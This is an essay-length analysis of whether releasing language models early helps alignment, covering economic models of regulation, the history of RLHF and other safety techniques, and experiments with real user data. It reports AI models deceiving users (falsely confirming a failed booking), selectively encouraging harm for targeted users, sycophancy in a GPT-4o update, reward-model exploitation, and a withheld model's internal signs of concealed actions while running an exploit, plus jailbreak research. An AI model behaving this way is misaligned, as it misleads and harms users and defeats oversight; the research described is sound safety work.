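Early release of language models does not fall entirely under either of Gans's cases, because offering a hosted model is reversible in his sense but publishing weights is not. The argument for learning through use is therefore strongest for hosted models.

Some effects of releasing a hosted model are also permanent. If OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT in early 2023, its users would have lost access, but rivals would still have known that a chatbot could attract a huge audience, and the money already invested in competing models would not have come back. Withdrawing a model can therefore end its use without undoing its effect on the pace of AI development. Gans's model covers only the effect on users, because in it the size of the benefits and damage doesn't depend on how quickly people adopt the technology.

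Withdrawing a technology also becomes harder as alternatives disappear. Gans points to nuclear power, where military needs shaped the choice of reactor design and the industry kept to it, although other designs might have been safer or more efficient. He warns that by the time a harm appears, one type of AI may be so far ahead that no useful substitute exists, and he suggests publicly funding other approaches. If the success of chatbots led researchers to neglect other designs, that would be a drawback of early release even if every chatbot could be switched off.

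Gans himself says in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), written for a general audience, that AI's unintended consequences will probably be difficult to reverse. He still opposes a pause, but recommends small experiments that can identify harms while it is possible to limit them, which is a much more cautious policy than offering a model to everyone.

### Testing on a limited group

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who can give a new system to a limited number of users before deciding whether to release it fully. How much such a small experiment can reveal is central to the paper. It quotes Sam Altman's view of AI's long-term risks, that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles also assume that use brings knowledge, but they do not conclude that the product must go to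 everyone.

The chance of learning something useful rises with the number of testers, quickly at first and then more slowly, until it reaches 100 percent. In one version of the formula, a test with 1 percent of the people needed for certainty has a 10 percent chance of success, and a test with 25 percent of them has a 50 percent chance.

If a small group of users is enough to reveal harm, much of the conflict between learning and caution disappears. Suppose that in the earlier example, testing the technology on 1 percent of users would reveal any harm with certainty. At *p* = 0.2, with irreversible adoption, the test would have an expected value of about 0.72, compared with 0.43 when the chance of discovery equals the share of adopters. If the technology proved harmful, only the people in the test would be stuck with it.

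Small tests usually miss rare failures. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in 10,000 conversations and about a 95 percent chance in 3 million. Early results can also mislead, which Guerreiro and colleagues model by letting short-run effects differ at random from long-run ones, so some uncertainty remains after any test. The argument for mass release is strongest for failures that are rare, mild enough to tolerate and easy to recognise when they happen. If a rare failure would be catastrophic, that is a reason not to look for it through mass release.

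Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. When uncertainty about harm is low, the developer and society both prefer immediate release to everyone. As uncertainty increases, society prefers to test on fewer people than the developer would.

Taxing a company for the harm it causes, economists' usual remedy, doesn't work well here. If the tax depends on the harm that actually occurs, an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too much. A regulator could instead charge in advance and adjust the tax for the developer's optimism, but developers would then have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should first decide whether a system needs a limited test, and then use the results to allow full release or order its withdrawal, which doesn't require knowing what the developer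 believes.

Some regulators already work this way. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test financial products on limited groups of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that a company would choose to restrict a release in order to learn about risks to society. They now cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as an example.

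Their policy still depends on the assumption that the developer can fully reverse the first release, so that it has no effect in the second period. Otherwise, the regulator could learn that a system was harmful and be unable to do anything about it. Like Gans, they also leave out what rivals might learn from a limited release.

### Both kinds of learning at once

People probably learn about AI both by using it and as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In the model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, by developing it further or deploying it more widely, and cannot scale it back down. Both scaling up and waiting can reveal whether the technology is dangerous.

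Some dangers may appear only when many people are exposed for a long time, as with the harm from leaded petrol. Such a side effect might not show up in a large but short trial or in a long study of a few people. Later evidence can also change what earlier evidence means. For example, if researchers discovered that a model could recognise their tests, they would have to reconsider its earlier good results.

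The regulator in this model doesn't know how much the company has learned privately, or exactly how far the company's interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume only that the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it gains more from success or suffers less from harm. They look for the policy that gives society the best worst-case result across everything the company might know and want under those assumptions.

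The policy they find is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator uses everything it has learned so far to set a maximum scale for the technology, equal to the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The company may go up to the limit without paying anything. The limit rises quickly if the evidence is reassuring and stays where it is if the evidence is worrying.

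This works because a cautious decision by a risk-loving company is informative. If the company knows no more than the regulator, no policy can do better than the regulator's own choice. If the company knows more and stays below the limit, it must have found reasons for caution that outweigh its appetite for risk. Society has less appetite for risk, so it benefits from the company's restraint too. The regulator therefore only needs to set an upper limit on the company's speed.

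Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this is the only such policy that a regulator would never want to change later. This matters because a company that expects a rule to change may alter its behaviour now to influence the new rule.

An adaptive speed limit could allow some early release, since the regulator may be unable to learn anything until systems are in use, and it could also involve a long pause. The theorem doesn't determine how high the limit should be, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how to enforce it. In June 2026, they thought the 2023 call for a pause on training the largest models seemed premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. They did not rule out that policy action would be needed later.

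The model has a single company. Several companies or countries would be harder to control, because one that obeyed a limit might fall behind another that did not.

### From finding harms to finding remedies

These economic models are mainly about discovering whether a technology is harmful. Once people know, they continue or stop. Alignment researchers also have to solve the problems they discover. If they find that a language model flatters its users, they still have to work out how to train it not to, and whether the same training will work on stronger models. Discovering a problem helps alignment research only if someone can then study it and has enough time to solve it.

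Gans considers remedies separately from learning. Governments could, for example, invest in cybersecurity or reliable sources of information to reduce the damage AI would do if it proved harmful. Such investment makes learning from use less valuable because there is less harm to avoid. At *p* = 0.2 in the reversible example, halving the damage from 4 to 2 cuts the value of finding out whether AI is harmful from 0.54 to 0.18. Progress on safety would therefore make AI safer to release but weaken one of the reasons for releasing it early.

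Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo showing that companies can put substantial effort into safer technology once concerns about harm emerge. They also found that patents on implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability law. Discovering harms can thus lead to remedies, but fear of liability can also deter inventors. Neither finding shows how much safety an industry gains from wider use, which a learning curve for safety would measure.

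Koh and Sanguanmoo come closest to modelling alignment research. In an extension of their model, a dangerous technology has some chance in each period of becoming safe, because researchers find a technical solution or governments create better institutions. They name AI safety research as an example. Waiting now gives people time to remove the danger as well as learn about it. An adaptive speed limit remains the best policy, but the regulator has to account for the chance of finding a remedy when setting it.

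They assume, however, that wider use of the technology never makes a remedy more likely, because harms at a large scale are harder to correct. Defenders of early release believe the opposite is true for alignment, at least up to a point. If they are right, the chance of a remedy in a model of alignment research would have to rise with use at first, and perhaps fall later as systems became too powerful or too widespread to correct.

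It would also need to include any effect of release on the time available to find a remedy, because doubling a small yearly chance of finding one barely raises the overall chance if the number of years halves.

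## Where today's safety techniques came from

Defenders of early release think it helps researchers find remedies as well as problems. The history of existing safety techniques partly tests that claim. If researchers invented a technique before the public could use the model behind it, and without customer data, release did not cause the invention. Release may still have mattered later, because years of use can shape a technique that began in a laboratory.

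### RLHF before chatbots

RLHF predates commercial language models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested it on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train AI on goals that people can recognise but not easily define. For instance, it is hard to define scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough definition may score well without doing what its designers wanted.

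In their experiments, paid contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned to give every clip a score, so that the difference between two scores predicted which clip a person would choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The reward model scored short clips of an agent's behavior, and the difference between two scores gave the chance that a contractor would prefer the higher-scoring clip. Equal scores meant a 50 percent chance, a lead of 1 about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 about 88 percent. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Training adjusted the reward model's scores to fit the contractors' choices while the agent learned to behave in ways that scored well. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

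Christiano and colleagues cite experiments with human feedback going back to 2009, and say their contribution was making it work for far more complex behaviour. They also found that agents could exploit mistakes in the reward model unless people kept supplying new comparisons during training. This weakness still limits RLHF, and researchers knew about it years before language-model chatbots had users.

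Paul Christiano, who led this work, recalls in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that he had hoped to have a version for language models by the first half of 2018. A colleague helped him build a prototype in 2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up.

The first full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models appeared in September 2019, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The team used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, which OpenAI had released to the public only the month before. The work had started in 2018, so the team could have learned little from that release. It bought its human ratings from Scale AI.

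With only 5,000 comparisons, GPT-2 learned to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and raters preferred its continuations to the original model's more than 85 percent of the time. Summarising was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the models had become "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source text. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some raters seemed to treat copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. When the researchers chose among four summaries themselves, they picked the same one as the raters only 46 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

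Ziegler and colleagues also limited how far training could change the model, by subtracting a penalty from its reward:

reward = score − *β* × log(new probability of the answer / original probability of the answer)

The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is about 2.3*β*. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model was not trained on and could not score properly.

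The next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), improved the ratings. The researchers gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly checked their work. When comparing two summaries, raters now agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The training also worked much better. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times the size that had only learned to imitate people's summaries.

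"Learning to summarize from human feedback" used public Reddit posts and 64,832 comparisons by hired raters, although selected customers could already try GPT-3 through OpenAI's API when the paper came out. The researchers did this work partly because they expected the mistakes of misaligned AI to become subtler and more dangerous as systems grew more powerful.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that their models had learned to write longer summaries, and that length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over imitation. Two years later, OpenAI partly attributed ChatGPT's wordiness to the same preference for longer text. In this case, researchers found the problem before mass release, and the release showed that it was still unfixed.

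### From summaries to assistants

Christiano thought the summarisation project had made RLHF ready for products. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products, an effort that Ryan Lowe came to lead and that produced InstructGPT. Deployment began to play a part in RLHF's development at this point, because API customers' requests covered a far wider range of tasks than summarising Reddit posts, although the basic method stayed the same.

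It was hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from the new data. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a note a researcher wrote soon after the release, lists separating the two as a useful next step.

Anthropic built a similar assistant without any customers. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues described experiments on the company's own models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. They wanted an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless".

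Their simplest technique was to put 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant before each user's request, so that the model would continue in the same manner. Two of the researchers had written the conversations quickly, and none showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. Adding these conversations made small models worse at other tasks such as programming, while large models performed about as well with them as without them.

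Reward models need many human judgements, which are expensive to collect. Askell and colleagues therefore first trained theirs on public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, such as the popularity of answers and the edits that Wikipedia's volunteers had reversed as vandalism. The reward models then needed fewer new ratings. The data came from large numbers of people using ordinary websites, so some of the information in user feedback was available without a public chatbot.

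The researchers also explained why they were doing this work in 2021. They wrote that earlier researchers had an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because no general-purpose, highly capable AI existed to study, but that language models had removed this excuse. Like Altman's argument, this one doesn't require the models to be released publicly.

In 2022 Anthropic trained an assistant with RLHF, months before Claude became public. DeepMind did the same that year with a chatbot called Sparrow, before its parent company, Google, had a public chatbot.

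The three companies did not arrive at RLHF independently. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, led the development of Sparrow after moving to DeepMind. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) quotes a history of DeepMind by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who credits Irving's arrival with turning the company towards large language models. Irving knew that OpenAI had built unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. People who changed jobs could therefore spread a safety technique and a sense of competition before the public saw a product.

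### How WebGPT became ChatGPT

ChatGPT also descends from WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet, which some of its developers regarded as alignment research. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021 after working on safety at DeepMind, recalls that John Schulman, one of OpenAI's leading researchers, was working on WebGPT at the time. Schulman argued that a model able to look things up would be more honest, and Ngo writes that this persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join the project.

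WebGPT was a question-answering model trained with RLHF, but its browsing was unreliable. A researcher close to the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". According to Ngo, ChatGPT used much of WebGPT's code, along with ideas and techniques from InstructGPT. These are the recollections of people who were there, and Ngo offers some of them only as his understanding.

Not everyone at OpenAI accepted the safety argument for WebGPT. In a reply to the essay, a researcher who was on its reinforcement learning team remembers telling the people involved that internet access was obviously a poor way to make models honest.

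If this account is right, public deployment and alignment research influenced each other. OpenAI's customers helped shape InstructGPT, and work that researchers had justified as alignment helped produce ChatGPT, the most widely used AI product in the world. Anyone who credits ChatGPT with drawing attention to alignment should also consider how far alignment researchers made ChatGPT possible.

### Later techniques

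RLHF needs a steady supply of human ratings, and companies have tried to replace some of them with AI ratings. In Anthropic's version, constitutional AI, a language model judges answers against written principles, and developers use its judgements to train the assistant. Ngo describes this as the first in a series of steps in which Anthropic also used models to write tests for other models and to help with red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave.

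None of these methods needs members of the public to rate answers or think up attacks, so they can partly substitute for deployment. But they miss some problems, because a model can't flag a fault or try an attack that it doesn't recognise. Ngo believes Anthropic now relies on AI help so widely that it cannot reliably tell whether its current models are deceiving it. Real users and outside experts with early access both provide independent checks on these methods.

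Principles can also come from experience. Askell and colleagues wrote that people and cultures differ over what counts as harmful, and that it also depends on who is using an assistant, where and when. A small group of researchers is unlikely to anticipate all of these differences. Ngo, for example, objected that three of the six kinds of harm in the introduction to Anthropic's early red-teaming research, among them "offensive" text and social bias, are matters of ideology. Wider use reveals such disagreements but does not settle them.

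Filters are the safety technique that most clearly came from deployment. They are usually classifiers, models that sort text into categories, and they check users' messages and the assistant's draft replies. According to Ngo, OpenAI began this work because users were getting GPT-2 to write pornography, including sexual material about children, particularly through a text adventure game called AI Dungeon. A separate team later built filters and monitoring for all of OpenAI's products.

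Ngo thinks AI companies copied both the terms and the methods of social media companies, which had been moderating content for years. He considers this a bad influence because he believes it led to political censorship. Whether or not he is right about the censorship, his account suggests that AI companies learned more from early release about where they needed filters than about how filtering works.

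Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, depends least on public use. Researchers need a model's weights and enough computing power to run it, but not its users. Ngo, who criticises much of Anthropic's other work, praises the early research of its interpretability team under Chris Olah, including studies of how models use patterns from earlier in a text.

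More recently, Anthropic has used interpretability to check its models. One reader of Ngo's essay points to the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release. While the model was writing a line of code that activated an exploit, researchers saw activity in a part of its internal representation they associated with concealed or deceptive actions. A company can run this kind of test on a model the public has never used. It's much less certain that such tests can reliably catch deception, and another reader offered to bet at nine to one that no method of this period comes close to doing so.

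In the same discussion, Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising AI, wrote that many interpretability researchers think their own field contains a lot of shoddy work and illusory progress. He thinks practical applications help show which findings are real. That is an argument for learning by doing, but a company can apply the findings internally, without public deployment.

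| Technique | Early work | Source of the data or the problem | Debt to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for games and robots | 2017 | Contractors comparing video clips | None |
| RLHF for style and summaries | 2019 to 2020 | Hired raters, books, news articles and Reddit posts | Little or none |
| General assistant trained in a laboratory | 2021 | Contractors, invented conversations, and public websites | None through a public product of Anthropic's |
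| RLHF for following instructions | 2021 to 2022 | Hired raters and API customers' requests | Wider range of tasks, from limited access |
| Feedback from AI | After Anthropic's first assistants | Written principles and a model's judgements | Not needed for the ratings, but use can reveal gaps in the principles |
| Filters for inputs and outputs | GPT-2 and after | Misuse by early users | Large, although the basic methods came from elsewhere |
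| Interpretability | Anthropic's early years | The internal workings of models | Little, since it needs weights and not users |

The table favours a modest version of the argument for early release. Researchers mostly invented these techniques in laboratories, but people's use of the models influenced what researchers applied the techniques to and which problems they treated as urgent. The two clearest benefits were the tasks that shaped InstructGPT and the evidence of misuse that led to filters. Limited access or an early downloadable model was enough for these, without a release on the scale of ChatGPT.

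Early deployment may have contributed indirectly to today's safety techniques by bringing in money, since OpenAI had said that income from the API would help pay for its research. However, the techniques that companies use today may be a biased sample. A list of them leaves out ideas that nobody pursued because commercial work took priority, and it favors methods that happened to be useful in products.

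### Whether RLHF is alignment research

How much this history counts as progress depends on what RLHF is meant to achieve. Christiano defended his work on it in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT launched. He said he had never expected simple RLHF to be enough for very capable systems, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI's actions, and an AI might behave well until it could cause harm too quickly for anyone to stop it.

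However, he thought the most plausible ways of dealing with these problems would still involve people judging what a model does, perhaps with help from AI. In 2017 most researchers he spoke to considered even the basic version impractical because human judgements were so expensive. They therefore saw little point in working on its deeper flaws. He hoped that showing the basic version worked would persuade them to start on those flaws.

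That next step was to include methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Such methods share many components with RLHF, including a model that learns from expensive judgements. Christiano also thought researchers would learn more from building RLHF and watching it fail than from predicting its failures in theory.

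He answered the objection, similar to John Wentworth's, that RLHF hides problems by training models to look good. He wrote that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or let weak supervisors train a model and have stronger ones check the results. He also argued that RLHF makes it easier to create realistic examples of a model misleading its supervisors, which researchers can then study. This is a good answer for researchers who look for hidden faults, but it helps less with a company that stops looking once its product behaves well.

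Ngo agrees that the theory behind RLHF was about alignment, but thinks the work soon became detached from alignment. He thinks a far-sighted person who only wanted to make AI more capable would have done almost the same things. He also argues that the promised next step more or less never happened, because Anthropic handed more and more of the judging to AI and did not develop principled ways for people to check it.

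Safety researchers' need for better models to experiment on also became a reason to build stronger ones. Ngo cites a 2019 interview in which Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough to discuss human values. Irving recalled in Mallaby's book that researchers struggled to make models follow instructions until they decided to "just make the language models stronger". Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this strategy inside OpenAI, so not all the researchers who developed RLHF supported the scaling that went with it.

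Ngo makes a similar point about Anthropic's 2021 paper. The company's researchers created a new kind of general assistant, the predecessor of Claude, to have something to align, rather than correcting an assistant that already existed.

He thinks nobody can reliably work out whether faster AI progress has been bad for the world, so he doesn't claim that it definitely has. He mainly accuses researchers of accepting convenient arguments for what they already wanted to do. He suspects Christiano's defence is another such argument, especially the claim that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without RLHF. Christiano's rough guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

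A technique's usefulness does not by itself settle whether it is alignment or capabilities research. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* gives even people interested purely in capabilities a reason to value the work, because a small model could match a far larger one. But a model that does what its users want is both better aligned with them and easier to sell. Marks made this point in reply to Ngo, writing that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems. If he is right, almost any success in alignment will also help companies commercially, so RLHF's commercial benefits don't show that it was only capabilities research.

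Marks also defended starting with a simple method, RLHF, because it gave researchers something to compare debate with. If they had tried debate first and it had worked, they could not have known whether the debating helped or human ratings alone would have been enough.

Another participant raised an objection that is harder to answer, arguing that companies will eventually fix any problem that is obvious and costs them money, so safety researchers gain little by fixing it early. On this view, researchers should instead work on problems that are difficult to demonstrate and that no customer complains about. Christiano accepted part of the premise, since he thought others would have been increasingly likely to develop RLHF anyway. This equally weakens the claim that his work sped up AI and the claim that it sped up alignment. The best remaining defence is that having RLHF sooner gave researchers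 more time to study its failures.

Some evidence suggests that common measures of alignment do not distinguish it well from capability. *Safetywashing* reported that scores on about half of the safety tests it examined, including tests of how well a model matches human preferences, closely tracked models' general ability. A higher score on such a test may therefore show only that the model is more capable, even if people do prefer its answers.

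The summarisation research of 2020 included a study that a product team might have skipped. Stiennon and colleagues examined what happens when a model is trained harder and harder to satisfy the same reward model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known critics of mainstream alignment research, had praised the paper because the researchers expected the method to break down under this training and measured how badly it did. When a reader pointed this out, Ngo called it surprising evidence and became somewhat more willing to see the work as "a reasonable bet at the time" that looked bad only in hindsight.

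Classifying individual pieces of research is more useful than classifying RLHF as a whole. Christiano himself warned against assuming that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and wanted researchers to show which important failure their work addressed. By that standard, measuring how a reward model breaks down is alignment research, while training an assistant to be more agreeable is mostly product development unless it teaches researchers something about supervising stronger systems.

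Research on supervising stronger systems has been disappointing so far. In a reply to comments on his 2023 post, Christiano admitted that he had expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Researchers therefore had to wait for more capable models, whether or not the public was using them. Marks's team at Anthropic still works on the problem, but Ngo expects most such research to produce training data for current models without showing how to supervise much more capable ones.

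## Experiments on what real users' data adds

OpenAI used customers' requests to train InstructGPT, but the history of RLHF doesn't show how much difference they made. Researchers can estimate this by training or testing one model on data from real users and another on a substitute, such as requests invented by contractors or an AI. Few experiments isolate the effect, because the two kinds of data usually differ in other ways too.

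### InstructGPT's prompts

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on prompts (the text users send to a model) from contractors and OpenAI's customers. The proportions changed between training stages.

| Training stage | Contractors' prompts | Customers' prompts | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Training the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
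| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

Contractors wrote the first prompts because customers seldom gave instructions to plain GPT-3. OpenAI used these prompts to train an early InstructGPT, which customers could try on a test page called the Playground. The prompts customers entered there supplied most of the data for the later stages of training. OpenAI did not use prompts from customers' finished products.

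The customers supplied only the requests. About 40 contractors wrote the sample answers and ranked the model's outputs, without knowing why a customer had made a request. OpenAI therefore learned from customers' data what people wanted help with, but not which answers they found helpful.

Ouyang and colleagues also trained one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two public collections of language tasks with written instructions, to see whether existing data would have done as well. They used about a million examples from each collection. Contractors compared every model with the same baseline, a version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate contractors' answers. They preferred InstructGPT to the baseline 73.4 percent of the time, the FLAN model 29.8 percent and the T0 model 26.8 percent.

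One likely reason is that the public collections favoured tasks a computer can mark, such as classifying text or answering factual questions. These tasks made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. Researchers with only the public collections would have had a poor idea of what people wanted from a language model.

However, these win rates don't measure the value of customers' prompts, because InstructGPT had gone through reinforcement learning and the FLAN and T0 models had not. The baseline is a fairer comparison for those two models, since it had also learned only by imitation. It easily beat both, even though contractors had written 89 percent of its prompts. Much of the advantage over public collections could therefore have come from paying people to write better examples.

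The test also favoured InstructGPT, because the test prompts came from the same service as the training data, though from different customers. A cleaner experiment would have given a second model all of InstructGPT's training, but using only contractors' prompts. Contractors based some of those prompts on uses that people had described when applying for access, but OpenAI could have collected such descriptions without letting anyone use the model.

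### Real and simulated users

Researchers outside the companies can now run similar comparisons on a public collection of conversations. From April 2023 to May 2024, volunteers got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) released a million of these conversations as *WildChat* and found that they contained more varied prompts, more languages and more kinds of potentially toxic use than the other public collections they examined.

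In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used WildChat in an unusually well-controlled experiment. They had small assistants talk to another language model that simulated a user, and trained them to get high scores from AI judges. Only the simulated user changed, while the starting assistant, the judges and the scoring rules stayed the same. One simulator was a model told to act like a person. Another was trained on real users' messages from WildChat.

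The researchers then asked 283 people to talk to the assistants and choose between them. The assistant trained with the role-playing model beat the original, untrained assistant 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. The one trained with the simulator that learned from real messages beat the original 58 percent of the time. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and write tidy messages, while people skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get annoyed.

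Giving the role-player a personality, such as impatience, closed part of the gap. On a set of tasks from other WildChat users, the assistant trained with the basic role-player beat the original 55 percent of the time. Adding a personality raised this to 61 percent, compared with 68 percent for the assistant trained with the simulator that had learned from real messages. At least in this experiment, a more capable model imitated people better only if it had learned from them. Using a larger model as the role-player made little difference, but a larger model trained on real messages raised the win rate to 75 percent.

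The benefit was largest in creative writing and role-play, with no significant difference in mathematics or programming. Suh and colleagues therefore give good evidence that real data teaches assistants to deal with people. This matters for alignment in the everyday sense of doing what users want, but we learn little from it about supervising systems whose work people cannot judge.

Training directly on real conversations has had less consistent results. *Magpie* (2024) describes a way to produce training data without users. The researchers gave Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, only the marker that opens a user's turn, so it generated a question and then answered it. Models trained on this data did better than one trained on 652,000 WildChat conversations. After a correction for answer length, the WildChat model won about 35 percent of comparisons with Meta's own assistant, while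 the best Magpie models won more than half.

This result could reflect the answers more than the prompts, because the answers in WildChat came from older OpenAI models. *WILDCHAT-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) kept WildChat's prompts and had more than 50 open-weight models write new answers. A training set built from these answers outperformed the one in *Tulu 3* (2024), a public training recipe, despite being only 40 percent as large. New answers can evidently make old prompts much more useful. But the Tulu set also contained WildChat conversations, so the comparison doesn't show that real prompts are better than invented ones.

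### Users' approval as a reward

InstructGPT learned from contractors' judgements, but a company with a popular chatbot can also train on its users' own ratings, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. These ratings cost almost nothing and come from the people the product is for. But users may approve of an answer because it flatters them or because they can't tell that it is false.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this danger with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from a version of Llama 3 that Meta had trained to behave safely. Over several rounds, the simulated users talked to the model and rated its answers, and the researchers trained it towards the answers with high ratings.

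In one scenario, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking software returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another scenario, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. If they rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them.

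Most real people would presumably not reward such answers, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 percent of users rewarding them. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged them, but behaved properly with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to notice in average ratings. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of truth or their interests) often showed little or no change.

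Attempts to fix the problem only partly worked. The therapy model remained harmful even when safety examples made up as much as 75 percent of the training data, though its scores on standard tests improved. The researchers also used another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the model stopped falsely claiming success and instead began talking users out of the trip.

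These experiments show that training on approval can produce manipulation, but they don't show how often this would happen with real people. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble and wrote the rules for what simulated users liked. They considered a similar experiment on real users too expensive and possibly unethical. Without deploying anything, they still identified a serious hazard of training on user feedback.

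Meta has tried a milder version on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would mark a message with a heart. They trained three versions of an assistant, all with rewards for helpfulness and safety. The second also received a small reward for predicted hearts, and the third received a larger one.

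| | No reward for hearts | Small reward | Larger reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from real users | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | (baseline) | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The assistants became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also learned to say goodbye, because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In some cases the third version repeatedly said goodbye to people who were not leaving. The reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals, since people seldom give a heart to an assistant that refuses a request.

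Hearts were still useful for prediction. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores closely tracked changes in the number of hearts real users gave. A company could use such a model to forecast how users will react to an update without training the assistant to please them. Han and colleagues warned against relying on the forecast alone, because it mostly measures whether the tone is positive.

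### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale in April 2025. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

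OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations had also made the sycophancy worse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

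This was OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that tested the changes one at a time. The episode is consistent with the results of Williams and colleagues, but it does not prove that thumbs-up ratings caused the flattery.

This episode is also mixed evidence in the debate about early release. Within days, ordinary use exposed sycophancy in GPT-4o that OpenAI's automated tests had missed, as defenders of early release would expect. But user ratings from ordinary use probably contributed to the sycophancy, and researchers had been writing about the problem in language models since at least 2022. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o, but none of the tests the company required before a launch measured it.

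OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update. More users in the trial would probably not have changed that decision, because the company was measuring whether people liked the model, and people like being flattered. Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch. It also planned trials in which volunteers would comment on a model before its release.

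### Attacks that users invent

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its training was meant to prevent. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) studied jailbreaks that users had already tried, instead of paying people to invent them or having a computer search for them. The researchers took 16,854 harmful requests from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of a million real conversations, and used GPT-4 to identify the tricks in each one. They then grouped similar tricks into 5,688 distinct kinds.

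Safety datasets written by paid workers contained far fewer kinds of tricks, between 66 and 84 in samples of 500 requests. Part of the difference is due to sample size. Counting tricks per request avoids that problem, and real users still used more, about six per request compared with about two.

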